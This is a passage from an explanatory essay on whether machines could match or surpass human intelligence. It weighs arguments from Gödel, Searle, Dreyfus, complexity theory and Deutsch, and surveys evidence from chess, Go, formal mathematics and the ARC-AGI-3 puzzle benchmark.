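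But a different design is only a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, and the machine may still be ahead everywhere. Machine B has a different pattern from the person's and leads in all three abilities. A pocket calculator works nothing like a person doing sums in her head, yet people are no longer better at any part of everyday arithmetic.

People may also lose a lead once it is discovered. When testers find a task at which people are better, developers can train machines for it, at least if they can score the results. The prediction also applies only while machines and brains differ in design. A machine could in principle include an accurate brain emulation and use it to test jokes. This possibility is a reason to reject the word "always", but it is not a forecast, since nobody has emulated even a worm.

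The prediction is therefore plausible if it means that people will keep a lead in some ability for a long time. This would prevent a machine from being better in every ability, but whether it would prevent superintelligence depends on the ability. If people stayed ahead only in recognising doctored photographs, a machine could still greatly outperform them in virtually every domain they care about. A lead in judging what other people want would be a greater obstacle, because much of politics, business and medicine depends on that ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not say in which abilities people will stay ahead. To show that people will always lead in an important one, somebody would have to find something that brains do and no machine could.

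## Does the brain do anything that no computer could do?

Philosophers and scientists have suggested that brains do several things no computer ever could, such as seeing that certain mathematical statements are true, coping with everyday situations or understanding a language. Being unable to do some of these things would limit what a machine can achieve. Others concern only whether a machine understands or feels anything, which doesn't matter for superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

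### Could a computer run a copy of a brain?

People who think computers could do everything brains do often start from the Church–Turing thesis, which the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached separately in 1936. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Nobody can prove it, because "following fixed rules" is not a mathematical term. Mathematicians accept it partly because Church and Turing defined these in very different ways, yet their definitions cover exactly the same calculations.

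The thesis is about people following rules, so to apply it to brains we also have to assume that a computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like, given enough time and memory. Physicists know of no natural process that clearly violates this assumption, but it is a claim about nature and could be wrong.

In 2010 David Chalmers argued from brain emulation to human-level AI.

1. The human brain is a machine.
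2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of it would be a human-level AI.
4. Therefore there will be human-level AI, unless something gets in the way.

Chalmers had in mind a period of centuries, and he allowed for obstacles including wars, disasters and a decision not to build such a machine. In his argument, he counted an emulation as intelligent if it behaved intelligently, whether or not it was conscious.

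He also pointed out that emulation doesn't automatically lead beyond the human level. Copying an average accountant's brain more accurately wouldn't make the emulation a better accountant than the original. But the emulation's owners could run it faster, make many copies, or alter its structure and keep the changes that helped. At 100 times normal speed, an emulated accountant would do a year's work in less than four days.

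Nobody has emulated even a worm, so premise 2 is still a forecast. To show that emulation is impossible in principle, a doubter would have to find something in the brain that no computer can simulate.

### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1989) thought that the brain does something in mathematics that no computer could do. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any set of axioms and rules, F, that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, then G would be false, and F could also prove the opposite of G. So if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its opposite, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

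Lucas and Penrose argued roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to some program F.
2. F cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. Therefore her reasoning is not equivalent to F, or to any other program.

The flaw is in step 3. The mathematician can see that G is true *if* F is consistent, but F can prove that too. To know that G is true, she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent, and Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that people don't know this. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, believed his axioms were consistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction in them.

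The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied more simply with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves, but this doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel's result to language models, accepts that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if we model it as a finite formal system.

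Penrose concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this physics operates in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states their theory requires would last at most about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too short a time to affect a neuron's firing. Hameroff and others dispute his figures. But even if Penrose is right, engineers might build a machine that uses the same physics, as he accepted. It would not be a computer in the usual sense.

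The Gödel argument is about performance. If it is correct, people can do some mathematics that computers can't, but nobody has yet produced an example.

### Dreyfus on skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI researchers were wrong to assume that intelligent behaviour comes from applying rules to facts. An experienced driver doesn't work through rules before braking, and she could not write down everything she knows about roads. If she tried to write it as rules, she would need further rules for when each one applies, and more rules for those. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practical experience, which let them notice what matters without searching through everything that might. He concluded that programs made of explicit rules would never match human intelligence.

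Dreyfus's criticism of rule-based programs has held up well. But it is a weak argument against trained networks, because nobody writes their rules. If skill is too rich to write down, that is a reason to expect training to work better than programming, as Sutton's bitter lesson also suggests. Dreyfus took neural networks more seriously than rule-based programs, but he suspected that a network would need a body and needs much like ours before it generalised as we do.

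This is also a claim about performance, and engineers can test it by giving a network a body or by seeing how well it performs without one. Robots are still clumsy at many jobs that people find easy, but a hard engineering problem isn't a barrier in principle.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers. The man is doing what a computer does, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols by their shape, and no amount of this gives the symbols meaning.

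Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and still not understand Chinese. The dispute continues, but it doesn't need to be settled here, because Searle stipulated that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the questions were about medicine and the answers cured patients, the patients would recover just as well whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese.

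Searle's Chinese room argument is about inner understanding, not performance. Someone could argue separately that a machine without understanding would fail on unfamiliar questions, but that would contradict Searle's story, in which the room gives excellent answers. Searle also believed that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

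In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and philosopher Barry Smith return to the question of what machines can do. Their argument has these steps.

1. To match human intelligence, engineers would need a mathematical model of the system that produces it.
2. This system is complex, in that it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and keeps changing how its parts interact.
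3. Nobody can model such a system well enough to predict its behaviour.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
5. Therefore no computer can match human intelligence.

Good evidence supports something like step 3. Weather forecasts are of little use beyond about two weeks, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow quickly. But predicting a system differs from building another system of the same kind. A climate model can't predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next March, but it can produce realistic Norwegian weather. Similarly, an emulated accountant might soon say things the original would not have said, yet still be a good accountant.

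Step 1 is weaker still, because engineers don't have to model a brain if some other system can do the same work. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a trained network learns only from past data, while people cope with situations nobody has met before. That would be a serious limitation, but it doesn't follow from the complexity of the brain. Researchers would have to establish it by testing networks on new situations.

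### Is human behaviour too hard to learn from data?

Even if a suitable program exists, finding it might take too long. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, though they grant that human thinking is a form of computation.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future, and can draw error-free examples of human behaviour from a distribution D. Each example is a pair. It consists of a situation s, which n bits are enough to describe, and something that a person did in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

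Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program picks a behaviour that a person might show. The fraction is the probability that a random guess would do so, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose 10 of 1,000 behaviours are acceptable, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n². A random guess is right 1% of the time, so the program needs to be right only 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

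Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. With n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of random samples of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to find out which. This can be hard because a good cipher's output looks random even though a short program generates it. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, on the standard but unproven assumption that there is no fast way to solve a large family of hard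 problems.

The proof is a reduction, which means that it turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

1. Suppose there is a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Run it many times, test the resulting programs on new samples and keep the best one.
4. If this program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does. These answers will almost always be right.
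5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara ruled out. Therefore no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves unlike people in an enormous number of situations. They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language and perception. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole.

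### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap in step 2. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but step 2 requires it to work on samples that may have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean human behaviour when they describe the problem, but almost any distribution when they prove the theorem. They have proved only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could generate, which computer scientists already knew.

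Guerzhoy shows the gap in the proof by replacing human behaviour with labels for photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Yet a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which takes little more than averaging the pixels.

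The general mistake is to assume that a particular case of a problem is hard because the hardest cases are. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a famous example. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that training even a network with two hidden units and one output is intractable in the worst case. People nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, because the data they care about are not the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* adds that the result is still a useful warning, because even if good weights exist, there may be no way to find them in a reasonable time.

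Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions from which a computer can draw samples quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, since it still allows imaginary people who utter meaningless strings. Real human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves.

A defender could try to repair the proof with human behaviour that really is impossible to learn, such as encoding messages with a secret list of random numbers. No machine could learn to predict the encoded messages without the list, but no person could either, and nobody would call a machine unintelligent for failing.

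Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Some network designs work well for particular kinds of data, as convolutional networks do for images, but there may be no design that works well for everything people do. Van Rooij and her colleagues still claim that building human cognition is intractable. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she and Olivia Guest also warn psychologists against mistaking AI systems for minds.

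The theorem's low bar, doing better than random guessing, creates another difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues. Random guessing will almost never produce a sensible twenty-word reply, whereas chatbots usually produce one that a person might have written. Van Rooij and colleagues say that careful tests reveal how different AI systems are from people. That is often true, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still do much better than random guessing. They could answer that the situations tested so far are too simple, and that no finite set of tests can refute a claim about how difficulty grows with the size of the situation. But then we also can't learn much from the theorem about situations of any particular size.

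Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people. If a program always found better chess moves than any person, it would fail at AI-by-Learning because people would not make those moves.

### A sample of one

One could list what any general intelligence must have and check whether machines have it, instead of looking for a proof. Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements in *What General Intelligence Requires*, drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He examines six closely: connecting symbols to things in the world, reasoning about causes, having a body, passing on culture, taking part in institutions, and dealing with other people's incentives. He argues that progress on one of these doesn't bring progress on the rest, so no single advance will produce AGI, but he does not argue that AGI is impossible.

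The requirement about symbols comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad thinks a language model is in this position, and that adding pictures doesn't help, because the computer turns them into more symbols.

People are the only general intelligence we can study, so it is hard to tell which of our traits general intelligence requires and which are merely human. Someone who had seen only birds fly might have thought that flight required wings and feathers, but aeroplanes fly without feathers and balloons without either. Bakshi acknowledges this problem. He tries to count something as a requirement only if a system without it would be unable to learn in a substantial range of domains, and he admits that this is easier to defend for causal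 reasoning than for having a body or a social life. To apply his test to having a body, we would have to know what a general mind without a body could do, and we have never seen one.

Bakshi says what would prove him wrong. For example, he predicts that progress in connecting symbols to the world will not carry over to causal reasoning. He would take a rank correlation above 0.7 between scores on the two, across at least ten families of leading models, as evidence against this prediction. The prediction looks risky, given the strong general factor in AI models' scores. But a high correlation wouldn't show that one ability includes the other, since it could simply reflect the models' size.

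### The same result by other means

Van Rooij and colleagues themselves note that different procedures can solve the same problem. A librarian can sort a shelf by repeatedly swapping neighbouring books that are in the wrong order, or by taking the books one at a time and inserting each in its place. Both methods leave the books in the same order. So even if the brain used a process that no machine could copy, a machine might still achieve the same results in a different way.

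Chess is the standard example, used in *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Dreyfus had argued that a strong human player "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, while a program can only "count out" possible continuations. Kasparov considered a handful of positions a second, and Deep Blue searched about 200 million.

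A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.8 billion (35⁶) ways to play the next six moves, counting each player's moves separately. Deep Blue could have examined them all in about nine seconds. It also skipped lines of play that a good reply had already refuted, which let it look much further ahead. It scored the positions it reached with a formula that included material and the safety of the king, then chose the move that led to the best score against the opponent's best replies. Its makers built it without knowing how Kasparov's brain recognised a promising move.

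Working through every possible continuation suits chess unusually well because the rules determine exactly which moves are possible. Nobody can list all the possible moves in a peace negotiation, so the method would not work there. But even if humans negotiate in a way that no machine can copy, that would not prove that a machine couldn't negotiate as well in some other way.

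## How far beyond human ability could a machine go?

Language models first learn by imitating human writing, but a machine can surpass the people it learns from by cancelling out their mistakes, or by learning from results instead of examples.

### How a machine can surpass its teachers

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If you follow the majority, you will be right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one adviser. With 101 such advisers, you would be right about 98% of the time.

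This works only if the advisers do better than chance and make different mistakes. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time. If they all learned from the same faulty textbook, asking more of them won't help.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this effect in chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data contained only the written moves, not the board or the rules. Transformers trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

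Such a network gives every possible move a probability. Suppose that in one position 40% of players find the good move and the rest are split evenly among ten different blunders, with 6% making each one. The network will blunder as often as the players do if it chooses at random according to these probabilities, but it will find the good move every time if it always chooses the likeliest one. Researchers control this with a setting called temperature, and a low temperature favours likely moves. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their simplifying assumptions, a network cannot beat its best teacher without lowering the temperature.

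They think the third network failed because its teachers were too alike. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They also warn that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions a human expert could not.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways a model can surpass the people whose writing it learns from. It can learn to rely on different people for different subjects, because lawyers write about law more often than other people do. It can also combine facts that nobody had put together. If one writer knows who taught a composer and another knows where that teacher was born, the model may be able to work out where the composer's teacher was born, although neither writer could.

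In one test, researchers trained GPT-2, an old language model, on texts by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. Real people often share misconceptions, so a model trained on their writing may not outperform them by as much.

### Learning from results

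In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned.

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
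2. A search uses the network to explore promising continuations, with 1,600 simulations per move. This usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's, and its estimates are closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the next search, so the program plays better games and learns from those.

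AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. The researchers also trained a network with the same design to predict human experts' moves. It did so more accurately than AlphaGo Zero but played worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and later favored some new ones that professionals had not known.

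Human skill did not limit this training because the goal was to win. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same method for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games. It then won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. The researchers trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go.

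A computer can also score results in mathematics, because a program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to prove statements by attempting proofs and having Lean check them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof practised on 80 million statements and, together with a geometry program, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. This was equivalent to a silver medal, so it had not yet surpassed the best people.

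*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a language model on the problem it is trying to solve. In a competition to write fast programs for graphics chips, the model wrote 512 programs at each step, a computer scored them, and training made successful approaches more likely. After 50 steps, the best program beat the best human entry. Across the competition's tasks, the method produced programs up to twice as fast as the previous best. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had released its model Astra's results on ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, all with proofs checked by the proof-checking program Lean.

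People's own ability therefore does not cap what they can train, at least where a computer can score attempts cheaply.

### Why the human level is unlikely to be a ceiling

Human brains have limits that have little to do with thinking. *Plenty of Room Above Us* mentions that neurons fire slowly and that a baby's skull must fit through the birth canal. A computer can fill a building, so the best possible intelligence is unlikely to be one that fits inside a human head.

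Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence*. On the timescale of evolution, our ancestors developed science and technology soon after they became clever enough to do so. Humans are therefore more likely to be near the minimum intelligence a technological species needs than near the maximum possible.

Some people argue that because all human brains are very similar, only a small change separates an ordinary person from Einstein, so AI will pass from one level to the other almost at once. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) replies that less intelligent people may have the same good design with more faults, like rocket cars with broken fuel tanks. Fixing such a car may take an afternoon, but this doesn't mean that someone who has built a very slow car of their own can soon make it fast. Grace still thinks AI far beyond human ability is likely, but she rejects the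 inference that it will pass quickly from ordinary human ability to Einstein's.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take.

- A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do almost three years of thinking in a day.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together greatly outperform any existing group. It would resemble an extremely large and well-run research institute.
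- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. Bostrom compares the difference to that between people and other animals.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve.

| Advantage | What a digital system can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Read several books in seconds | Read a book in several hours |
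| Processing speed | Think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once, on better hardware | Think at roughly the same speed for life |
| Memory | Memorise large parts of the internet and keep much more in working memory | Keep a handful of items in mind at once |
| Independence from hardware | Move to a better computer, perhaps while running | Keep the same brain |
| Exact copying | Produce a copy with everything the original has learned | Teach a student for years |
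| Sharing experience | Pass on what one copy learned directly to the others | Describe the experience in words |

Most of these advantages increase speed or collective intelligence. Making copies helps less than it may seem, because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. A vote among a thousand copies of one adviser is no better than that adviser's own judgment, unless something makes the copies think differently. Copies can still divide up the work, but Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much smarter a group of similar models can be than one of its members.

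Neil Lawrence has suggested that machines may also have a disadvantage. People take in and pass on information so slowly that they have to summarise the world in simple ideas. A machine that can handle far more data may never need to form such ideas, so it may not learn how.

Quality of thinking is harder to measure than speed, but at least in chess, a program can play better without examining more positions. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won with almost 900 times fewer positions because its network was much better at choosing which ones to examine.

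### Are processors millions of times faster than brains?

A neuron rarely fires more than about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at around 4 billion cycles a second, about 20 million times as fast. Signals also travel much faster in machines. *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives a maximum of 75 metres per second for nerve fibres and reports that machine signals can travel about four million times faster.

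One tick of a processor does far less than one moment of brain activity, so a processor's faster clock doesn't imply that a machine can think 20 million times faster than a person. Suppose a brain has 100 trillion synapses, each of which passes on one signal a second. If imitating each signal takes one multiplication, the brain does the equivalent of 100 trillion multiplications a second. A processor core that runs at 4 billion ticks a second and does ten multiplications per tick does only 40 billion a second, so it would need about 42 minutes to imitate one second of brain activity.

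Computers make up for this by using many processors at once, but coordinating them also takes time. The brain-sized simulation by Lu and colleagues, for example, ran at least 65 times slower than real time. A better measure of speed is how long a machine takes to finish a whole task. A chatbot that writes 100 words a second is about 40 times as fast as a person speaking, if the words are equally good.

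The clock speed matters most when each step depends on the one before. If a neuron can fire 200 times a second and you recognise a face in half a second, your brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. It can still recognise the face because billions of neurons work at the same time. This parallel work doesn't help with a calculation of a million dependent steps, which a processor can finish in less than a thousandth of a second.

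### Limits that would apply to any machine

Physics limits how fast and efficient a machine could be. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side, so a planet-wide machine could not combine information from all its parts into a decision faster than that. Energy is also a limit, because by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer running on 20 watts, the power a brain uses, could in theory erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Even if imitating one synaptic signal required erasing a thousand bits, that would be enough for tens of thousands of brains like the one in the example above. No existing computer comes close to this efficiency.

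Some problems are so hard that extra speed barely helps. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination, and each additional item doubles the number of combinations. A computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more items, because 2²⁰ is about a million. But Genewein and colleagues note that an approximate answer may be good enough. For example, a delivery company can use a short route without proving that it is the shortest.

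Intelligence also can't supply information that nobody has. No machine, however intelligent, could predict the result of a fair lottery before the draw. Better measurements would help weather forecasters only a little. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by at most 20 days, and probably less, since the smallest disturbances grow faster.

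Experiments take time too. If developing a drug requires two years of thinking and six years of trials, a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in less than a day, but the whole project would still take six years. The machine might design better trials or replace some of them with simulations, but it could not make patients recover faster to get results sooner. Building factories and laboratories also takes time.

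These limits rule out a machine that knows everything or can do anything. But Genewein and colleagues say the limits do not settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing. The limits also apply to people, so they are no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

### AIXI, an ideal that no computer can run

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has mathematically described the most intelligent possible agent, at least by one definition. His agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure, which is the weighted total of an agent's performance over all computable tasks.

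1. Consider every computer program that could be producing what the agent sees and the rewards it gets.
2. Give shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit.
3. Discard every program that does not fit what has happened so far.
4. For each possible plan, calculate the average future reward over the remaining programs, using their weights.
5. Take the first action of the best plan, observe the result and repeat.

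Suppose AIXI sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 and has to predict the next one. "Double each time" gives 8, while "add 1, then 2, then 3" gives 7. If the shortest program for doubling is 10 bits long and the shortest for the other rule is 13, AIXI gives doubling eight times as much weight. If these were the only two possibilities, it would give 8 a probability of 8/9. If the next number were 7, AIXI would drop the doubling rule.

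No agent has a higher average than AIXI over all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more. Other agents can still beat it at particular tasks, as a program that always answers 7 would in this example.

No computer, however powerful, could run AIXI. The calculation depends on what every possible program produces, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve as they get more computing power, but the simplest ones need vastly more power for each small improvement. The theory also places AIXI outside the world it acts in, so the calculation leaves out the possibility that AIXI might damage its own computer. Genewein and colleagues report that newer work addresses this problem.

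AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure, but even this ideal learner makes mistakes before it has enough evidence. We can't use it to work out how far a real machine could surpass people, because nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a real machine.

### Tasks that leave little room for improvement

How far a machine can surpass people also depends on the task. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, perhaps the best human player ever, lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years at the top. A perfect program could therefore have done only slightly better against Tinsley than the strongest human players did.

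Chess may be similar, because experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at 10⁴⁷. A computer that examined a billion billion of them a second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to finish.

Go left machines much more room to surpass humans, though human results alone would not have shown how much. The Elo scale measures players' strength, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. A version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the program that beat Lee Sedol. With that gap, the weaker program should win about one game in 4,000.

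Mathematicians can sometimes calculate how much room for improvement is left. In 1955 Paul Erdős asked how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, A and B, so that no difference between a number in A and a number in B occurs too often. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different differences. The groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} are worse, because the difference −2 occurs twice. In the best possible split, the number of times the most common difference occurs, divided by n, approaches a constant as n grows. Mathematicians do not know the constant exactly, but each better way of splitting the numbers lowers the upper bound on it.

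| Source of the bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 |
| *Learning to Discover at Test Time* | 0.380876 |
| *Aster* | 0.380874 |
| Later record that *EvoDuet* cites | 0.380871 |

*Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that beat the earlier AI record after 40 rounds of improvement. The later AI record appears in the logs in *EvoDuet* (2026). Ethan White proved in 2022 that the constant is greater than 0.379005, so no person or machine can improve on the human bound by more than about 0.5%. Machines have so far improved on it by about 0.015%.

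A small lead can still matter, as in a race or an auction. But if every task were like checkers, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be impossible, because nothing could *greatly* exceed human performance. Many important tasks are clearly different. Medicine, for example, probably leaves far more room for improvement than checkers does, since people still die of diseases with no known cure.

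### Could a machine understand things that people cannot?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning they can already understand anything that anyone could explain.

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. People are universal in a similar way, because they can create and understand explanations of any kind.
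3. There is no level above universality.
4. Therefore a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can use computers to make up for both.

Deutsch thinks people could build a machine that thinks as we do. He denies that it could have a better kind of thinking that would always be beyond us.

Step 2 is a conjecture about people, and it doesn't follow from step 1, because being able to run any program is not the same as being able to understand any explanation. A person carrying out a superintelligent program by hand could, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, write down excellent answers without understanding any of them. The argument is still attractive because it explains why people can understand quantum mechanics, which our ancestors never needed to survive.

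Time matters even if step 2 is true. Suppose an explanation has 10 million steps and each takes ten seconds to grasp. A reader would need about 14 years of full-time work to go through it once, and would forget most of the early steps before reaching the end. She could ask a computer to summarise it, but she would have to trust the summary.

Finding an explanation is also much harder than following one. Many students can follow Einstein's theory of special relativity, but few could have come up with it. Two scientists may be able to understand the same theories and work at the same speed, yet one may need to try a hundred ideas and the other a billion, because the first has better judgement about what to try. Deutsch could say that this judgement is itself knowledge, which the second scientist could learn. Perhaps she could, but until she does, the first scientist thinks better, even at the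 same speed. AlphaZero had this kind of advantage over Stockfish.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a different reason machines might surpass us only in speed and memory. AI systems learn mostly from human writing, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. The researchers imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only what people knew before Newton, and think it highly improbable that it would discover general relativity. AlphaGo Zero is some evidence against a general barrier to new concepts, because it found new strategies without human examples. However, its makers gave it the rules of a small, artificial world, whereas a scientist has to work out the rules. If the barrier exists, it limits machines that learn from human writing, and a machine that learned from its own experiments might avoid it.

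Even if Deutsch is right, machines could far surpass people. A machine that had a scientist's judgement, thought 1,000 times faster and ran as a million cooperating copies could outperform any human research institute at most intellectual work. It would then be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. Deutsch's argument would mean only that people could in principle understand the machine's discoveries, given enough time.

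## Which human abilities have machines already surpassed, and how is that tested?

Machines have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016. By October 2026 they were also better than most people at working out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles, better than nearly everyone at advanced mathematics problems with definite answers, and better than champion debaters at changing people's minds in writing. They still did badly at open-ended research, and people still had clearly better dexterity and lasting memory.

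### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out what their actions do and what the goal is, then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation behind the test first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. People can solve every game, though not everyone necessarily solved all of them. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A machine's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs.

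When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, under two sets of conditions.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

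A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and it lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condense long conversations.

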